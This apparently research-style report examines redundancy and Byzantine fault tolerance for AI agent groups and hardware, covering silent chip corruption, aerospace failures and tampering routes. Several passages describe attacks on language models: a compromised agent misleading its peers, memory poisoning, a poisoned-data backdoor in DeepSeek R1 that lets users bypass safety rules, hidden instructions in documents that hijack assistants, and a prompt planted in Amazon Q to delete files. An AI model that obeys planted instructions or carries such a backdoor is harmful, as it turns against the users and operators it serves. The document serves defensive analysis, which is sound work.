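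When every agent could talk to every other, the strong agents' accuracy on 30 commonsense questions fell from 85% before the discussion to 17% after it. The weaker agents also ended at 17%. On average, about six of the seven agents finished with a wrong answer, although only one was compromised at the start. A group of seven can tolerate two Byzantine members by the 3f + 1 rule, but that rule assumes that sound machines keep following their protocol even when they receive false messages.

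In Lee and colleagues' own method, each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores the senders' claims about themselves. The agent discards up to F of the answers that score below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. With F = 3, the strong agents' accuracy on the same questions fell from 83% to 82%. On 100 mathematics problems, it fell from 81% to 78%, whereas under CP-WBFT it fell from 81% to 50%.

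The proof behind this method guarantees that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. It does not guarantee that high-scoring answers are right, so a persuasive wrong answer could still spread. The strong agents also gained nothing from the discussion in these tests. If a sound program can count the votes, polling the agents before they talk may be safer.

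The agents in this experiment gave wrong answers but didn't become attackers. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) warns that one compromised agent could take over a whole network by exploiting the trust among its members. Chu also describes an attack that used only ordinary queries to plant false entries in an agent's memory and succeeded 98.2% of the time. Such entries can influence later, unrelated tasks. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that persist across sessions.

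If compromise spreads between agents, the number of bad agents can quickly exceed the limit a group tolerates. Suppose a group of 100 tolerates 33 bad agents and starts with one. If each bad agent converts one more per round, there are 32 bad agents after five rounds and 64 after six. If each instead converts 0.9 others on average before operators reset it, the expected total ever compromised is about ten. For agents that communicate, a corruption model should probably limit how fast compromise spreads as well as how many agents are bad at the start.

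Agents can also be compromised together without infecting one another, if they all read the same malicious text. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) consider this threat in a system that votes on proposed changes to cloud servers. The validators have to read the proposal and the evidence for it, either of which may contain hidden instructions to approve. He and Yu use validators with different models and roles, prevent them from making changes, and estimate how strongly their errors are correlated. Without better evidence, they treat validators from the same model family as if they always failed together. Riskier changes need stronger approval, and some validators have a veto.

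He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 scenarios. On held-out cases, excluding ambiguous ones, it approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single validator. If approval had to be unanimous, three independent validators with that same 18.5% error rate would approve 0.6% of unsafe changes and four would approve 0.1%, so the prototype did about as well as three or four independent validators. This is encouraging for honest mistakes, but as with shared backdoors, past errors are poor predictors of the effect of a new malicious text.

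Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, addresses a different weakness of earlier designs. In those designs, one agent leads each round, so several bad leaders in a row can cause long delays. In Jo's system, some agents write answers in parallel while others score them, and a robust rule combines the scores. In Jo's experiments, the system tolerated bad agents and improved the quality of the selected answers. Lee and colleagues object that the rule is fragile when honest agents' scores vary widely, and that every scoring agent must be connected to every agent that writes answers.

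## Failures and tampering recorded in deployed systems

Software that runs across many machines usually assumes crash faults, in which a broken chip stops and the others take over its work. But some defective chips keep running and return wrong results without raising an error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. Such a chip is Byzantine even though nobody is directing it. A design with f + 1 copies trusts any answer that arrives, so it gives no protection against such a chip.

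### Chips that compute wrong answers

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres silently corrupt data. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 hardware platforms, with no clear improvement in newer ones. These figures are lower bounds because they include only the chips that Google's tests caught. Meta (2025) also reports about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older problem of randomly flipped bits.

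The usual cause is a manufacturing defect that factory tests missed, or damage that develops with use. In Google's tests, the median defective processor gave a wrong output about once every 1,200 hours, or seven weeks. For defective AI accelerators running training jobs, the median was about once every 1,100 hours.

These rates are high enough to affect any large training run. If a model is trained on 10,000 accelerators, and ten of them are defective and each err once every 45 days, the run gets a wrong result every four or five days. Reported figures are of the same order. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 processors. It also cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini.

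*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 graphics processors (GPUs) during 35 million processor-hours of monitored training at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days.

The errors vary widely in frequency and size. Ma and colleagues compared 15 faulty machines with healthy ones. On the worst, 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while three machines showed no errors in that test. On another machine, the wrong values in one step were off by an average of nearly ten trillion times the correct value. A ratio can be that large because the correct value is close to zero, but Lei and colleagues also saw very large absolute errors. One GPU should have returned about −8.6 × 10²⁰ but instead returned a value near zero, a large positive number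 or infinity. By contrast, *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU whose errors were smaller than 0.001.

The theorems about neural networks with bounded outputs therefore don't cover a faulty chip unless the component receiving its output clips the values. Experiments that flip one bit at a time are also an imperfect model of a faulty chip. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports simulations of a GPU's circuits in which only a minority of the bit-flip errors changed just one bit.

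Damage during training often goes unnoticed. Only three of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues reported caused a visible failure. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately altered a tenth of the values in a training run by up to 10%, the *loss*, which measures the model's error, at first changed by less than 5%. Ma and colleagues found that models trained on faulty machines ended up with different weights but a similar loss. During fine-tuning, however, some faulty machines caused sudden jumps in the loss and in some cases ruined the model. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) also reports occasional jumps, which engineers traced to one faulty GPU.

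Errors with little immediate effect can do the most lasting harm. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into two small language models during training. Errors in the calculations that determine which parts of a text the model draws on barely changed the loss at first, but they left the largest difference at the end of training. Errors in most other parts of the forward calculation caused larger jumps in the loss, which then faded.

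### Rerunning on the same chip

Every fault that Lei and colleagues confirmed came back on the same GPU, seconds to days later. One GPU passed every test after a restart, but its fault returned a month later.

The faults also depend on the operation and the data. On one GPU, the errors appeared at regularly spaced positions in the result, all computed by a single execution unit. Its matrix circuits gave wrong answers for inputs that its ordinary circuits handled correctly. On another GPU, a multiplication failed only for numbers in certain ranges. Von Neumann's model, in which every part fails independently with the same probability, does not describe this behaviour.

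A faulty chip may repeat its mistake when it is used to check its own results. Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?* quotes Peter Hochschild, a Google engineer, on a processor core that encrypted data incorrectly, so that only the same core could decrypt it. A test that encrypted and decrypted data on that core would have passed. If a chip gives the same wrong answer every time, running the computation on it three times and taking a majority vote won't correct the error.

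But many faults are intermittent, and repeating a computation on the same chip can reveal them. On one of Lei and colleagues' faulty GPUs, only one of 50 identical training runs gave a different result. If a fault affects 2% of runs independently, a second run exposes an error in the first about 98% of the time. Training software often computes intermediate results twice anyway, to save memory. Lei and colleagues caught 12 of the 18 incidents by comparing short fingerprints of the two results.

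When results differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Matching results can also be wrong. Xia and colleagues propose repeating the most sensitive calculations on the same chip, assuming that faults are brief and won't affect both runs identically. They tested this with simulated one-off faults, so the tests provide little evidence about a permanently damaged circuit. For the other calculations in the forward pass, their system compares each worker with the median of the rest, which can expose a worker that is consistently wrong.

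A different chip is a more dependable check. Ma and colleagues' 15 healthy machines all gave exactly the same results for the same computation. Zheng and colleagues built a system for ByteDance that uses this property:

1. When a training run behaves oddly, the system divides the cluster into two groups that process the same data from the same saved state.
2. It compares hashes of the results at the points where one set of layers passes its output to the next.
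3. Once it has found the first stage that differs, it compares that stage layer by layer with a healthy group until it finds the faulty GPU.

This resembles refereed delegation, except that neither side tries to deceive the referee. The system has handled 40 incidents. Ordinary stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs because they did not use the operations and values that triggered the faults.

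Testing chips only before use would also miss many faults. In Zheng and colleagues' records, a quarter of the faults appeared before deployment and 40% appeared about a year after it.

For ordinary bad chips, triple redundancy on separate chips should work well. If one chip in a thousand is defective, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen chips are defective is about three in a million. Two defective chips would also have to give the same wrong answer on the same input to win the vote. This calculation assumes independent defects, so it doesn't cover a design flaw shared by every chip of one type.

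### Aircraft and spacecraft

In 2008, while technicians were loading propellant for Space Shuttle mission STS-124, one of the shuttle's four main computers disagreed with the other three. A second computer disagreed seconds later, and the remaining two split during troubleshooting. None of the computers was faulty. A cracked diode had degraded the signal from a unit that sent data to all four, and they read that signal differently.

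This is the Byzantine input fault that Lamport and colleagues had described in 1982. Four computers can survive it only if they compare the values they received.

In another failure in 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots, injuring more than 100 people. The aircraft's design should have tolerated the faulty unit involved, one of three supplying flight data. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that this unit had sent brief, false spikes in the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

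The flight computers compared all three readings with their median to detect bad ones, but they used the average of two readings to control the aircraft. After a spike, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike was present when that period ended, the computers could use it. The weakness was in how they combined the readings, because the median would have stayed within the range of the two good readings.

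The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but an automated system called MCAS relied on only one of them at a time. Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* includes the aircraft in a list of integrity failures because faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Comparing the two sensors could have revealed that one was wrong, though not which.

In October 2025, an Airbus A320 briefly pitched down by itself. Europe's aviation regulator named a malfunction in one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons as a possible contributing factor. In November, Airbus said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and asked airlines to modify about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. The regulator made the work mandatory.

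An A320 has two of these computers, and others that can take over some of their work. The public notices did not explain how corrupted data got past this redundancy. The remedy for most of the aircraft was to restore an earlier software version. Radiation may strike one computer at random, but whether the resulting error is dangerous can depend on software that thousands of aircraft share.

### One bug in many copies

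The Ariane 5 rocket that failed in 1996 had two identical units for measuring its motion, one active and one in reserve. Schneier on Security recounts that the software converted a number to a 16-bit format too small to hold it, and the rocket destroyed itself. The reserve unit ran the same program on nearly the same inputs, and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second before the active one.

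In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These were crash faults, the mildest kind in theory, but a system whose copies all ran the affected software could lose every copy at once. A standby computer without that software, or one that installed updates later, would have kept working.

An AI service can have a shared bug without crashing. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem of three bugs that had worsened its Claude models' answers over the previous weeks. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong servers, so retrying often didn't help.

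The other two bugs affected servers that used Google's TPU chips. One was a wrong setting that occasionally caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in English answers. The other was in the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chips. This bug could cause the program to select the wrong set of likely next tokens, depending on the batch size and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools.

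Voting among several answers could fail if they all came from servers with the same bug. Anthropic also runs Claude on Nvidia and Amazon chips, and copies on those chips would not have had the TPU compiler bug. Comparing results across hardware could have exposed it, though ordinary rounding differences make exact comparison difficult. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

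### How tampering reaches an AI system

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes *sabotage*, which makes a model less capable, from *subversion*, which makes it serve an attacker. Performance tests usually reveal sabotage but may miss subversion, because a subverted model can behave normally until it encounters a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne describe one recorded attack on a model and otherwise rely on experiments and analysis.

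Different kinds of tampering with a system of AI agents can reach different numbers of copies. A corrupt agent's permissions mostly determine whether its output is bounded. An agent that can only vote yes or no can do limited harm with each message, but if it can run commands or transfer money, capping the length of its answers does little to limit the damage.

An attacker who replaces a model's weights before the operator copies them corrupts every copy, so adding copies doesn't help, but a separately obtained model might give different outputs. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing saved versions of the weights and verifying their checksums at each stage of development. They expect crude changes, such as setting weights to zero or adding noise, to be fairly easy to detect because the model's error rises sharply.

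A narrower change can be much harder to notice. In a 2023 demonstration that did not attack a deployed service, the company Mithril Security edited an open model to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon while leaving its other behaviour almost unchanged. It then uploaded the model under a name that closely resembled the original developer's.

Signatures protect only against changes made after signing. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, Russian hackers broke into the process that SolarWinds used to package its software. The company then signed the malicious code and distributed it to 18,000 customers. A customer who compared the software with the signed original would have found no difference. The attack went undetected for 14 months.

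Banerjee and Aarne record a 2025 case of poisoned training data. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text. Users could then exploit the resulting backdoor to bypass the model's safety rules. Every copy of the model has this backdoor, and models from other companies that collected the same text may have one too.

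Comparing the weights with the developer's original doesn't reveal poisoned training data, since the original is already corrupt. Using different models helps only if their training data differ enough. Poisoning the data used in later stages of training usually requires inside access, but Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to check those data less carefully. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, a language model used as a filter could not remove the poisoned examples even when researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

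If each copy of a model runs on its own hardware, a defective chip corrupts only one copy. During training, however, chips combine their results, so one wrong value can spread through the whole cluster and end up in the finished weights. Every copy of those weights inherits the error. Running extra copies on other chips therefore protects against chip faults while the model is in use, but the developer has to catch training errors before copying the weights.

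Checksums can also catch these errors. Lei and colleagues check some matrix products with a method similar to Freivalds's test, but with a fixed vector of ones instead of a random vector. This is suitable for accidental faults, but an opponent who knew the vector could change two entries in the same row of the product by opposite amounts and pass the test.

**A malicious text that all the agents read.** Schneier on Security notes that since 2023, attackers have hidden instructions in emails, documents and websites to hijack AI assistants. If all the agents read the same text, one attack can affect them all. Copies of the same model are likely to respond in similar ways. Using different models may help, but the attacker can test the text on several models and keep the version that works on most of them.

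Restoring the original weights doesn't help either, because the weights were never corrupt and the agents may read the same text again. It is probably more useful to limit what the agents can do after reading untrusted text, and to have ordinary software check proposed actions without reading that text. The recorded attacks were mostly on individual assistants, so the claim that one text could defeat a whole voting group rests on analysis and experiments such as He and Yu's.

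If an attacker controls one agent and the others still work correctly, extra copies give protection because they can outvote it. An operator can also restart the hijacked agent from a trusted original. But the hijacked agent may persuade or infect the others before they vote. The evidence for this comes mainly from experiments, such as those by Lee and colleagues.

**A corrupted voter or orchestrating program.** Most agent systems have a program that instructs each agent, collects the answers and decides what to do with them. Whoever controls this program controls the result, and can also change the agents' instructions so that their agreement is no longer evidence that the answer is right.

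Two cases from 2025 show how shared instructions can be corrupted. In May, xAI's Grok chatbot on the social network X brought up a political topic in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. In July, an attacker inserted a prompt into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Q, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error had prevented the code from running.

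Neither system used a vote among agents, so the possibility of an attacker capturing the voter is still supported only by analysis. Trusted originals help if operators review and sign the program and its instructions before release. A check on the final action helps only if it runs where the corrupted program can't alter it.

| What is corrupted | Copies affected | More copies of the same model | Different models | Trusted original | Checking answers | Evidence |
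|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, before copying | All | No help | Help if obtained separately | Helps if signed before the tampering | Helps where a test exists | Analysis and a demonstration |
| Shared training data | All, perhaps other models too | No help | Help if trained on different data | No help | Helps where a test exists | Recorded for DeepSeek R1 |
| Chip running the model | One, if each copy has its own chip | Help on other chips | Unnecessary | A healthy chip gives a reference result | Helps | Recorded |
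| Chip used in training | Potentially all later copies | No help after training | Help if trained separately | An earlier, sound checkpoint helps | Helps during training | Recorded |
| Text read by all agents | Potentially all | Little help | Some help | No help while the text remains | Helps if separate from the text | Recorded for single assistants, analysis for groups |
| One agent | One at first | Help if it can't infect the others | Help | Helps after a restart | Helps | Experiments and analysis |
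| Voter or orchestrating program | The final result, perhaps all agents | No help | No help | Helps | Helps if outside the program's control | Recorded for shared instructions, analysis for voters |

None of the entries is a guarantee, even where a test exists. For example, if a coding assistant has been poisoned, tests may catch code that doesn't work but miss a subtle security flaw.

### What incident records miss

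Records of silent faults include only the faults that somebody found. Zheng and colleagues describe engineers spending days or weeks looking for software bugs before they suspected the hardware. Adding instrumentation to the program made some faults less frequent, so investigating a fault can hide the evidence. Manufacturers couldn't reproduce the fault in 36% of cases when Google returned suspect chips to them. Google had selected those chips as promising cases, so the percentage doesn't apply to defective chips in general.

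Faults may also appear to recur on particular chips partly because of how investigators confirm them. Zheng and colleagues' 23 GPUs all had confirmed faults, and an error that happened only once is much less likely to enter such a sample. ByteDance's two studies also differ on where faults occur. Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as a source because error-correcting codes protect it, but Lei and colleagues found a flipped memory bit that error correction had missed.

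Deliberate tampering is less well documented. A backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves no incident to report, and a company that finds one may have reasons not to publish it, so we can't infer how common tampering is from the small number of public cases. We also don't know how often redundancy has prevented harm, because a vote that overrides one bad answer rarely leads to a public report. Estimating how well voting works in practice would require operators to publish how often their copies disagreed and how often the majority later turned out to be wrong.
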